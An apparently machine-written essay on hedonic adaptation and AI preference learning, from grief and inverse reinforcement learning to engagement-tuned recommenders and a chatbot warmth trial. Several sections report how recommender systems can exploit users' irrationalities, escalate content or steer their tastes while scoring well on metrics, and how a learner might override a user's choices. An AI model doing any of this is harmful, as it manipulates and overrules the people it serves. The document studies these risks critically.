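Moller's first regret is that a quick recovery seems to show that the dead person was less important than both spouses had believed. If a baseball team plays just as well after losing its star, he was not as important to it as people thought. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder reply that a marriage, unlike a team, has no games to win. A wife may have given her husband his love of modern dance or made him question beliefs he had always held, so he can do well without her and still be largely the person she helped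 him become.

Moller's other regret matters more for a value learner. He argues that people perceive value partly through their emotions. People with certain emotional disorders, for example, often do badly in games of chance because bad outcomes no longer strike them as bad. Similarly, a widower who feels little has lost some of his grasp of what has happened to him, and Moller calls his resilience a form of blindness. He allows, however, that people may be better off overall recovering as they do.

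Moller imagines the Super-resilient, who would walk through fire for their spouses but, when a spouse drops dead in front of them, shrug and check what is on television. Most people find them disturbing, which they would not if adaptation were always welcome. Moller also imagines the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as deeply after fifty years as after half an hour. They understand their loss but are extremely unhappy. Moller argues that even if ordinary grief is a healthy middle course, it has the drawback that we understand our losses less well than the Sub-resilient do.

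This argument assumes that people must keep feeling a loss to keep understanding it. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder doubt this, since a short, intense grief may give someone lasting insight into what he has lost. Smuts, in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, thinks Moller is wrong about why the prospect of recovering from grief dismays us. Smuts thinks it is dreadful because we will no longer care about the person, whatever we still understand about her.

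### Do reasons for grief expire?

In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić (2018) describes the same puzzle from his own experience. His mother died suddenly at 55. He grieved intensely, but within a few weeks he was living much as before. She was still dead and he still loved her, so his reason for grieving had not changed. Yet he did not think he was wrong to grieve less.

The puzzle arises because grief is about something. Marušić contrasts it with a fever. His grief would have ended if he had found out that his mother was alive, but no discovery can end a fever in that way. Sensations such as the sweetness of a cake or the ache of a tooth are like the fever. An ache may be a poor guide to whether the tooth is damaged, but it isn't a claim about the world that could be false. In grief, anger and fear, we see something as a loss, a wrong or a danger, so these emotions can fit their objects or fail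 to fit them. Someone who finds the tenth slice of cake less sweet than the first hasn't overlooked anything about the cake, but when grief fades, we can ask whether the griever has overlooked something about the death.

Marušić considers several explanations of why less grief becomes appropriate and finds none that works. The passage of time is not enough, because someone who wakes from a ten-year coma and learns that his mother died in the accident that injured him has as much reason to grieve as if she had died yesterday. It also isn't enough that grief is a healing process, or that people have children to look after, because these facts concern the griever's needs, while his grief is about the person who died. Nussbaum suggests that a dead parent gradually becomes less central to one's life, but Marušić thinks that might be one more thing to grieve over. He concludes that reasons for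 grief do expire but that a griever cannot understand why, because he can attend to his loss or regard himself as a creature that heals, but cannot combine the two points of view.

Peet and Pitcovski, in *Emotion, Attention, and Reason*, offer a less mysterious answer by analogy with belief. A woman counting the windows of the Chrysler Building is surrounded by evidence for thousands of other beliefs, but she is not irrational if she ignores it. Likewise, a son can have a permanent reason for sadness without having to respond to it all the time. Just after his mother's death he ought to attend to that reason, partly because he has to rebuild his life around the loss. Later, his children and his work have stronger claims on his attention, though sadness is still fitting when he thinks of her.

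Peet and Pitcovski's account explains why episodes of grief become rarer better than it explains why they become weaker. Marušić was presumably thinking hard about his mother's death when he wrote his essay, yet he reports that by then he felt hardly any grief. Even if the account is incomplete, it gives a learner a useful distinction between what a person has reason to feel and what the person is currently attending to.

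### Good and bad adaptation

These cases suggest two questions about any adaptation to something bad. The first is whether anything was wrong apart from the feeling itself. If a man stops noticing the smell of the paint factory where he works, and the fumes are harmless, he has lost only a nuisance. The second is whether anyone can still do something about the cause. A hungry woman's distress gives her and others a reason to find food, so if it fades, she may not get any. If Moller is right, a widower loses some understanding when his distress fades, but the distress could not have brought his wife back.

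Anger can be harder to classify. Marušić's later book *On the Temporality of Emotions* (2022), introduced by New Books Network under the same title, extends the puzzle from grief to anger. An employee who has got used to her manager's insults feels better, but the insults continue and she might have been able to stop them. If the manager retired years ago, losing her anger harms her much less.

Neither simple view is enough to draw these distinctions. The woman's getting used to hunger counts as good under the defect view, taken as a claim about pleasure, because she suffers less. It also counts as good under the preference view, because she no longer asks for food.

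### What a learner should record

An AI system learning a disabled user's values should record how she feels now separately from what she would give up to be rid of her condition, and note whether she had the condition when she answered. If she hasn't answered, people with the same condition are a better source than people who imagine having it. If she says she values being disabled, the system should record that as a preference, and check whether she has merely adjusted to her condition only where it would make the same kind of check for anyone else.

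When someone has had few options, the learner should store each of her preferences with the options she had when she formed it. "Does not want to see a doctor" means something different when the nearest clinic is two days' walk away than when it is in her street. Her contentment is evidence of how she feels, but much weaker evidence that treatment would not help her, so the learner should also record her health and what she has to eat, and ask her again if a clinic opens nearby.

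As a widower's grief fades, the learner should lower its estimate of how sad he is but keep its estimate of how much his wife matters to him, unless he gives it another reason to change that. Ten years after her death, he may hardly ever open the folder with her photographs. A learner that treated his fading grief like a listener's fading interest in an album might delete the folder to save space.

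## Whether behaviour can show which view is right

The widower who never opens the folder of photographs may care less about his wife than he once did, or he may care as much but think of her less often. He would leave the folder shut in either case, so a learner could watch him for another ten years without finding out which is true. Similarly, a learner cannot tell from the listener's choices, however many it collects, whether her adaptation is a preference or a defect.

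### Two explanations of the same choices

In the baseline model, a single baseline lowers the value of every record equally, so it cannot change which record the listener prefers on any one evening. Suppose instead that each record has its own baseline, equal to the pleasure she has come to expect from it.

| Record | *c* | *h* | *c* − *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The album, played daily for three weeks | 8 | 6 | 2 |
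| An old favourite, not played for a year | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| A new record | 5 | 1 | 4 |

She plays the new record. One explanation is that her reward function is *c* − *h* and she plans perfectly. Another is that her reward function is *c*, but her faulty planner subtracts *h* from each record's value before comparing them. Both explanations predict that she will pick the record with the highest *c* − *h* from any selection. If she sometimes slips, and slips less often when the gap between two records is large, they also predict the same slips. They agree about longer plans too, as long as both planners add up *c* − *h* over the same periods.

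But what the service should play depends on which explanation is right. If the first is right, it should play the new record, which is worth 4 to her, while the album is worth 2. If the second is right, it should play the album, which is worth 8, although she would have settled for 5. She loses 3 units if the service wrongly plays the new record and 2 if it wrongly plays the album. The old favourite is 1 unit worse than the best choice in either case, so a service that couldn't tell which explanation is right might reasonably play that.

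Offering her a treatment that resets *h* to zero would not show which view is right. A perfect planner with the reward *c* − *h* would accept because a lower *h* raises her reward, and the faulty planner would also accept because it subtracts *h* anyway. If she refused, a learner could explain this by adding a taste for variety to her reward function or a fear of treatments to her planner.

### Why simplicity does not help

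Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever reward function it is given. The proof assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

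When several theories fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations of the listener do very well:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just makes her do what she does.
- She plans perfectly, and her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.
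- She always picks the worst option, and her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. These explanations contain almost nothing else, so hardly any explanation can be shorter. Yet a service that accepted the first explanation would have no reason to help her, and one that accepted the third would try to stop her from doing whatever she did.

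Every sensible explanation can also be matched with another of about the same length, in which she wants the exact opposite and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. The two explanations of adaptation are just as close in length. Each contains one instruction to subtract *h*, and moving that instruction from the reward function to the planner barely changes the program.

The claim about simplicity is less secure than the proof that any reward function can fit. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a few basic operations to be short to write. They also offer only informal arguments that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones. The tie between the two explanations of adaptation does not depend on those arguments.

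A learner also cannot always hedge the way the music service did with the old favourite. That worked because only two reward functions were possible. If every reward function is possible, then whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to supply normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these already, because they often agree about when someone is acting against her own interests.

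### When the planner is known

Even if the learner knows that people plan perfectly, some ambiguity remains about what they value. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and machine-learning researchers developed their methods separately and both encountered this problem. One source is potential shaping, which adds reward when a person enters a state and subtracts it when she leaves, with an adjustment for discounting, without changing her best choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that richer data on behaviour cannot remove this ambiguity.

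The original baseline model, with one baseline for all music, gives a surprising example. Suppose the listener plans perfectly over an endless future and gives each period *γ* times the weight of the one before. Adding up the periods gives

discounted total of (*c* − *h*) = *K* × (discounted total of *c*) − a constant

*K* = (1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ* + *γa*)

The constant depends on her starting baseline, the discount and the speed of adaptation, but not on what she plays. If *γ* and *a* are both 0.5, *K* is two thirds. Since *K* is always positive, the plan with the highest total of *c* also has the highest total of *c* − *h*, so she would choose exactly like someone who never adapted.

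A service that only picked records could safely use either reward function in this case. The choice would matter if the service could also change how fast she adapts, because slower adaptation can raise her total of *c* − *h* but does not change her total of *c*.

A learner can also go wrong if its model omits a state that affects people's choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of missing states. If the music service kept no record of recent plays, for example, the reward it learned for the album would include the effects of those plays.

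Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a learner that is even slightly wrong about how people discount the future, or about how actions change the state, may infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. In the baseline model, the speed of adaptation determines how playing a record changes the listener's state, so a slightly wrong estimate of that speed could have this effect. Their result describes the worst case, and they suggest that a learner might avoid it by considering a narrower range of reward functions.

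### Evidence beyond choices

The service could ask the listener how much she is enjoying the album while it plays. If her ratings stay at 8 but she keeps choosing other records, she is avoiding something she still enjoys, which looks like a planning fault. If her ratings fall to 2, she is not making that mistake, but the loss of pleasure could still be a defect or part of what she values. Her ratings might also have fallen because she recalibrated the scale, with no change in her pleasure.

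Regret is evidence that a choice was a mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets smoking. A learner could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) notes that many people also seem to regret the time they spend on online platforms. If the listener often wishes she had stayed with her album, that gives the defect view some support. But she may be comparing a new record that has become familiar with an album that seems fresh again after a break. Someone who has fully adapted to a loss may also have stopped regretting it.

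People sometimes accept inconvenience or expense to restrict their own later choices. Evans and colleagues describe Beth, who takes a longer route to a vegetarian café because she knows she would give in if she passed the doughnut shop. A perfect planner whose reward is *c* − *h* has no reason to do this, since the plan she thinks best today will still seem best tomorrow. So if the listener pays for a lock that limits her album to one play a week, she probably expects to disagree with herself later. The payment does not show whether her present or later judgement is mistaken. Her state when she chooses the lock may also affect her choice. Just after hearing the album for the first time, projection bias might lead her to lock out everything else. Not paying for a lock would prove little, because people often fail to foresee temptation.

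Present moods have less influence on choices people make for their future selves. The service could ask the listener in January what it should play in June. If she chooses the album and then skips it in June, her earlier choice conflicts with her later behaviour. But she may have chosen it expecting to have had a rest from it, so the service should specify the circumstances, for instance that she will have heard it forty more times. Projection bias will still affect her answer. In Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Owain Evans gives the example of someone who promised to clean the house but goes to a party instead, and asks, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" Either could explain the broken promise.

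The most direct method is to ask about her meta-preferences, in this case whether she would like the album to stay fresh. Her answer may adapt too, and it may depend on how the service asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently when the order of the questions changed. The service could ask before and after the album's appeal fades, vary the order of its questions, and trust answers that stay the same. But her answers may be stable because she adapted long before the first question.

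These answers are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them. A planner could make someone say the opposite of what she wants in every survey. Designers dismiss that possibility because they assume people are usually sincere and know something about themselves. With that assumption, the answers can help distinguish the explanations.

Looking inside the decision process might provide further evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and judge from the cards that his hand is weak, or she may want him to win and judge from his confidence that his hand is strong. If we could read her program, we could see what she was estimating and why she called. With a human brain, researchers would first have to establish what the signals meant. If they found a signal that stayed at 8 while the listener's choices followed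 *c* − *h*, they would still need a reason to think it represented the listener's values.

### Building in biases, or learning them

Evans and colleagues made an early attempt to account for known human faults when inferring preferences from behaviour. Their model allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards and so abandon their plans when temptation is near. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. Under a model without temptation, her choices implied that she preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges also thought she did.

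In another experiment, Evans and colleagues included a desire for variety among the explanations they offered the judges. Their model could not represent this explanation, because it gave each restaurant a value that did not depend on recent meals. If the model had allowed for boredom, it might have assigned a lower probability to temptation. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the model's assumptions match theirs, and the researchers called for other ways to evaluate such systems.

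In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated agents moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. The learner watched their behaviour, inferred what they wanted and planned for them. The table gives the average reward the learner obtained, as a percentage of the maximum.

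| What the learner assumed about the agents | Reward obtained |
|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| They plan well apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| They plan as they did in other tasks where the learner knew what they wanted | 89.5% |
| They plan almost perfectly, with faults to be learned | 86.4% |
| Nothing about how well they plan | 2.6% |

Learning the faults helped only when the learner had something else to rely on. Using a neural network to approximate planning also reduced the method's performance. For agents who planned perfectly, the learned planners obtained about 87 per cent of the maximum, compared with 98.1 per cent for an exact model of planning.

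Neither successful approach transfers easily to adaptation. Learning from tasks where we know what people want would require knowing what they want after they have adapted, which is the point in dispute. A learner that assumes nearly perfect planning will favour the preference view from the start, because on that view the listener has no planning fault.

Later researchers have found cases where imperfect choices are informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole wherever the rewards are, so a learner cannot tell from her path which reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but a learner can infer her preference from this only if it knows she is an optimist. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that a learner can identify how people weigh two kinds of mistake in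 some yes-or-no decisions, even if they decide imperfectly. That is a much narrower problem than working out why someone has stopped playing an album.

People may also change their choices because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer such people's preferences. If an observer knows only that a person's average shortfall from her best option disappears over time, it can work out which option is best but not how much better it is than the others. With stronger assumptions about how she improves, it can also estimate the options' values. In both cases, she is learning about a reward function that stays the same. The listener, however, may never settle on a best record, because playing any record makes it less appealing.

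Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used a language model to identify human feedback that was probably biased, and gave that feedback less weight in training another model. They simulated people who favoured the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The resulting model chose correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training and under 2 per cent for models trained without the adjustment. The method gained at most one percentage point for biases that the language model could barely detect.

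Those questions had agreed answers. For example, a woman can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. There is no agreed answer to how soon a listener should tire of an album, so a judge looking for errors of adaptation would have to rely on whichever view its designers or its training had given it. Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism, and defend their method partly by arguing that it corrects only errors with a long experimental record.

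### How often people change their answers

Some changes have nothing to do with adaptation. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6 to 20 per cent of the time, which gives an idea of how many such changes to expect. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Of those, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions, and 132 completed all five.

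Each comparison described two patients by eight characteristics, including the years of life a transplant would give them, their drinking, their criminal record and their time on the waiting list. In one of the easier comparisons, which Keswani and colleagues list in the extended version, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second 10, but the second had the advantage on everything else. In the hardest comparisons, each patient had the advantage on four. The researchers shuffled the order of the characteristics and the positions of the patients so that participants would not just remember their earlier answers.

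Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models were less similar when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). When they divided people at the median on both measures of stability, 147 were stable in both their answers and their models, and 153 were unstable in both. For one type of AI model, trained separately on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. In that group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session also became less accurate over later questions.

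A music service should therefore not take every skipped album as a sign of adaptation. It could repeat questions within and between sessions, as the study did. Changes within a session give a rough measure of noise, and any extra changes between sessions are more likely to reflect something lasting. Even then, the service would need to ask people why they had changed. Two weeks is also too short to show how people adapt to a marriage or a new house.

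### The danger of learning people's faults

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI should not learn people's irrationalities first, even as a step towards working out their values from their behaviour. A system that knows only people's irrationalities can achieve its goal by exploiting them, whereas one that knows only their values has to offer them something they value. Armstrong's post *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) therefore recommends that AI systems learn preferences labelled as preferences, rather than biases labelled as biases.

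Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the argument with a simulated video service that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploit irrationalities. The chance that the user finishes the video is

e^(−*D*² − *E*²)

where *D* is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *E* is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user gains 10 − 100*D*² from watching, compared with 0 for doing something else. Tricks therefore make the user more likely to watch but never make watching more worthwhile.

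A service that knew both users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos but left them worse off, with an average reward of about −2.4. A service that always chose the video closest to their preferences got them to finish about 46 per cent, with an average reward of about +3. Among the services that aimed for completed views, one that started out knowing only preferences did the least harm at first, and one that started out knowing only weaknesses did the most. Their results converged as they learned more from what users watched.

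Because of the convergence, a service with the wrong goal eventually learns people's weaknesses even if designers withhold that knowledge, so withholding it mainly delays the learning. Gorman and Armstrong also decided in advance which features were irrationalities, whereas designers do not know whether adaptation is one.

The preference, defect and changing-state views all require a system to know how quickly the listener tires of things and how long a rest she needs before she enjoys them again. A service designed to keep her listening could use those facts whichever view it was built on, so calling adaptation a defect does not by itself give a system much more power to exploit it.

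Treating adaptation as a defect gives the system a reason to overrule the listener. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system serving an imperfect planner can gain by overriding the planner's choices, even if it has the right reward function. In the earlier table, the listener chooses the new record. A service using the preference view has nothing to correct, but one using the defect view calculates that the album would give her 3 more units, and that it could secure them by taking the choice away from her. If the defect view is wrong, each correction makes her worse off, and the service may treat her complaints as more evidence that she plans badly.

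## How software tuned to engagement meets adaptation

Many companies tune their feeds, video sites and chatbots to engagement, meaning the clicks, minutes and return visits that people give them. A system tuned this way only has to learn what brings people back. If people leave when their pleasure fades, it may learn to stop offering a favourite for a while, to find something new, or to offer something stronger each time.

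### Holding pleasure steady

Suppose a viewer deletes a video app unless it gives her at least *g* units of pleasure an evening. In the baseline model, her pleasure is *c* − *h*, so the app has to show her a video worth *h* + *g*. Watching it raises her baseline by *a* times her pleasure, or *ag*, so the next evening's video must be worth *ag* more. The table shows a hypothetical example in which *g* is 2, *a* is 0.5 and her baseline starts at 4.

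| Evening | Baseline *h* | Video must be worth | Felt pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 2 |

She feels no better on the fourth evening than on the first, although the video is worth 50% more. She also has more to lose by stopping. Her baseline has reached 8, so an ordinary video worth 4, which would have felt neutral before she started, now feels like −4.

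Suppose the app has nothing worth more than 10. It reaches that limit on the fifth evening, and if she kept watching after that, her pleasure would fall to 1, then 0.5, and so on, for a total of 12 units over all the evenings. If the app had shown her videos worth 10 from the start, she would have felt 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, which also adds up to 12, because the total depends only on where her baseline starts and ends. Escalation gives her no extra pleasure, but it keeps her at or above her threshold for five evenings instead of two, so an app that makes money from each visit earns more by escalating slowly.

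The derivation makes four assumptions that may be false:

- She has one baseline for all videos. If each kind of video had its own baseline, which fell while she watched other things, the app could rotate among them instead of escalating.
- She never takes a break. Three evenings of ordinary videos would bring her baseline down from 8 to 4.5, and a video worth 6.5 would then please her as much as one worth 10 would have before the break.
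- Familiar videos end up neutral. If they always kept 1 unit of pleasantness, the videos would have to improve by only 0.5 an evening. If they kept 2 units, the videos would not have to improve at all.
- She comes back only for pleasure. If habit brings her back, the app can let her pleasure fade.

The model also doesn't specify what makes one video worth more than another. The table could describe a viewer who needs increasingly violent fights or one who learns to expect increasingly good documentaries.

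### When tastes move instead of the baseline

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, describe adaptation in a way that gives a recommender no reason to escalate. They represent a user's tastes by a list of numbers, *π*, with one number for each feature an item can have, and each item by a matching list, *v*. Her rating of an item is higher the better the two lists match. Tastes can then change through three mechanisms, each with a speed *γ* between 0 and 1:

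mere exposure: change in *π* = *γ*(*v* − *π*)

operant conditioning: change in *π* = *γ*|*s*|(±*v* − *π*)

hedonic adaptation: change in *π* = *γ*(*π*\* − *π*)

Here *s* is surprise, which depends on how far a rating differs from a running average of past ratings, and *π*\* is a fixed set of tastes the user tends to return to. The sign before *v* is positive after a pleasant surprise and negative after an unpleasant one.

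In the paper's example, Alice does not like sport, but her feed keeps showing it to her. Under mere exposure, every match moves her slightly towards liking sport, even if she didn't enjoy it. Under operant conditioning, a match that is better than she expected moves her towards liking sport, and one that is worse moves her away. Under hedonic adaptation, she drifts back to disliking sport whatever the feed shows, because the formula does not include *v*.

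In the baseline model, by contrast, everything the viewer watches changes what she needs next, because it moves the standard against which she experiences things while her tastes stay fixed. Curmei and colleagues instead let her tastes move but keep their resting point fixed. The case for a fixed resting point is weaker than they imply, because they cite Brickman's study as showing that major life events had a negligible effect on happiness, and the effect on the accident victims was not negligible. Their work does include the moving standard that causes escalation, as the running average in operant conditioning, and they acknowledge that this part is closer to research on adaptation.

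In their simulations, that running average made the user's tastes rise and fall in cycles. When the system always recommended whatever it expected the user to rate highest, the first recommendation was a pleasant surprise, so her taste for that kind of item grew and the system recommended more of it. Her expectations also rose, until one item fell slightly short of them. Her taste then weakened, her ratings fell further below her expectations, and she became bored. Once her expectations had dropped, something else could pleasantly surprise her, and the cycle began again. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings and suggest that they may come from a flaw in the model.

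They also collected measurements of how fast enjoyment fades. All the ratings in the table are on a 100-point scale.

| What people rated | Period | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker on an everyday object | 3 days | 4.5 |
| An image from a web search | Six viewings of 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75 |
| A painting | Three viewings of 15 seconds | about 12 |
| A song | From 10 seconds in to one minute in | 15 |

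Repetition can also make people like something more. In another experiment, people rated the shapes of imaginary products, and each extra viewing raised the rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. Designers of a recommender therefore cannot assume that showing something again will make people like it less. The falls in liking are large for such short periods, but a song that becomes tiresome within a minute may be enjoyable again the next day, in which case the listener was only satiated. None of these experiments tested whether people wanted a stronger song or painting afterwards.

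### Two scores that can mislead

Companies often judge a recommender by engagement, and some also check that it offers varied recommendations. Curmei and colleagues showed that a system can improve both scores by manipulating its users. If tastes never change, the best compromise between average rating and variety is softmax, a rule that recommends every item some of the time but favours those with higher predicted ratings. The researchers altered this rule to recommend only items that lay in the direction the user's tastes had just moved.

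For users with fixed tastes, the altered rule did worse than softmax. For users subject to mere exposure, it did better on both scores, because it led them repeatedly through the range of possible tastes and they came to like each new thing they saw. A manager looking at the figures would see happier users with broader interests. The simulation used only two features and 1,000 items, and Curmei and colleagues did not test their models on data from a real service. Even so, the simulation shows that doing well on both scores does not rule out manipulation.

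Adaptation partly protected the simulated users. When Curmei and colleagues combined it with mere exposure, adaptation pulled users' tastes back towards their resting point, so those tastes changed less. On the same grounds, they criticise earlier models as implausible for letting recommendations increase people's interest in a subject without limit. The escalation in the baseline model has the same flaw unless something caps it.

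### What happens in real feeds

Researchers have looked hardest for escalation on YouTube, mostly in politics. Many have used sock puppets, automated accounts that watch videos according to a rule while a program records the recommendations. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) describes two studies that used accounts with no viewing history. In one, about 5 per cent of the paths through the recommendations led from moderate channels to extreme ones. In the other, 16 per cent did. Neither study measured how many people take such paths. The system also can't personalise recommendations for an account with no history, so later researchers had their accounts watch videos first.

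*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared the recommender with the choices of real people. Some bots copied real users' viewing, while others started with the same history and followed the recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content than the bots that copied people. The difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos, which suggests that these users chose more partisan content than the recommender would have led them to. The paper adds that no study supports the more alarming early stories of radicalisation, though several audits found that recommendations leaned to one side.

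These results are evidence against a strong claim about YouTube's recommender, but they are a poor test of whether adaptation causes escalation. A bot cannot get bored, so if the system learns to offer stronger videos from a person's fading interest in mild ones, a bot that clicks on everything will never trigger that process. The behavior of bots that copied real users does reflect those users' boredom, but a user might also choose partisan videos because he always liked them. And a more partisan video does not necessarily give its viewer a stronger feeling.

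Regulators' complaints about TikTok mostly concern repetition. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published in November 2026, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes research by Amnesty International in which children who engaged with videos about mental health could end up with a feed of depressive and suicidal content. This escalation doesn't require users' pleasure to fade, because a system that detects an interest in sadness will recommend sadder videos.

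Research on phone use also points to causes other than fading pleasure. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, paid some people to use social media less for a time, and they continued to use it less after the payments stopped. In the baseline model, a rest lowers the baseline, so the apps should have pleased these people more afterwards. Their lower use suggests that a habit had weakened instead. When people could limit their own future screen time, many did so and cut down substantially. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. An app can therefore keep people using it through habit and poor self-control, even if their pleasure fades.

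In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each user with the latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The ranking favoured angry tweets and attacks on political opponents. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking had picked. Hostile content can attract clicks the first time anyone sees it, so adaptation isn't needed to explain this finding either.

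At least four processes could therefore fill a feed with extreme content, and only one of them involves adaptation.

| Process | What researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Pleasure in milder content fades | The same person's ratings of a fixed kind of content fall, recover after a break, and fall more slowly if the content gets stronger |
| The system learns an existing interest | The feed changes soon after the first clicks and then settles |
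| Anger and alarm attract attention | Extreme content gets more clicks even from newcomers |
| People go looking for it | Searches and subscriptions run ahead of recommendations |

Platform records alone would rarely show why someone clicked, because a click looks the same whatever caused it. Researchers would learn more by randomly assigning groups to different strengths of the same stimulus for several weeks and repeatedly asking people how much they enjoy it.

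### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with a chatbot. They varied how much it behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. This behavior included joking, simulating emotion, claiming personal experiences and confiding in the user more over time.

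They controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers can add to a language model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, with strengths from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warmest). At 0, the model behaved as usual. In a preliminary test with 297 people, each increase in strength made the model seem more relationship-seeking and barely affected its coherence.

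In the main trial, 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with a model that either did or did not remember their earlier conversations. Of these participants, 89 per cent completed the trial. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

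The table compares people who used the two relationship-seeking versions with people who used the two relationship-avoiding ones. The differences are in points out of 100, except for the health measures.

| Measure | Difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +11 in the first session | Down to +4 by the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Stable |
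| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Sadness rose in all groups, and faster with warmer models |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | The feeling weakened in all groups, and faster with warmer models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 at the end | |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant | |

The warm versions also put people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. People who had discussed personal matters for a month ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics. The model's memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

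The headline figures make the fading look larger than it was. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points in all. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold models, which rose by 0.19 points a session. The baseline model predicts this pattern. If people get used to whatever they have, a chatbot that is better than they expected should lose appeal and a disappointing one should gain it. A gap that shrinks from 11 to 4 over nineteen steps implies an *a* of about 0.05, a tenth of the value in the earlier illustrations. To keep an 11-point lead, a chatbot would have to gain a little over half a point of appeal each session.

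Making the chatbot warmer might not achieve that. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a strength of 0.5, and people liked the warmest model less than the moderately warm one. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the unease that almost-human robots can cause. This naturally limits escalation, but the trial kept each person's chatbot at one strength throughout. Someone who had spent a month with a moderately warm model might find the warmest one less off-putting than a newcomer would.

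Scale recalibration could also explain some of the change. People who talked to a charming model every day may have become stricter about what counts as engaging, and those who talked to a dull one may have become more lenient. Helpfulness ratings stayed stable, so people had not become harsher or kinder about everything, but they might have recalibrated only the engagement scale.

### Wanting more while liking less

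Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as a separation of liking from wanting, since the model's charm faded while sadness at parting grew. They sorted participants by how their own answers changed:

- 45.2 per cent came to like the model more and want it more.
- 18.1 per cent came to like it less and want it less.
- 13.8 per cent liked it more without wanting it more.
- 23.0 per cent wanted it more although they liked it less.

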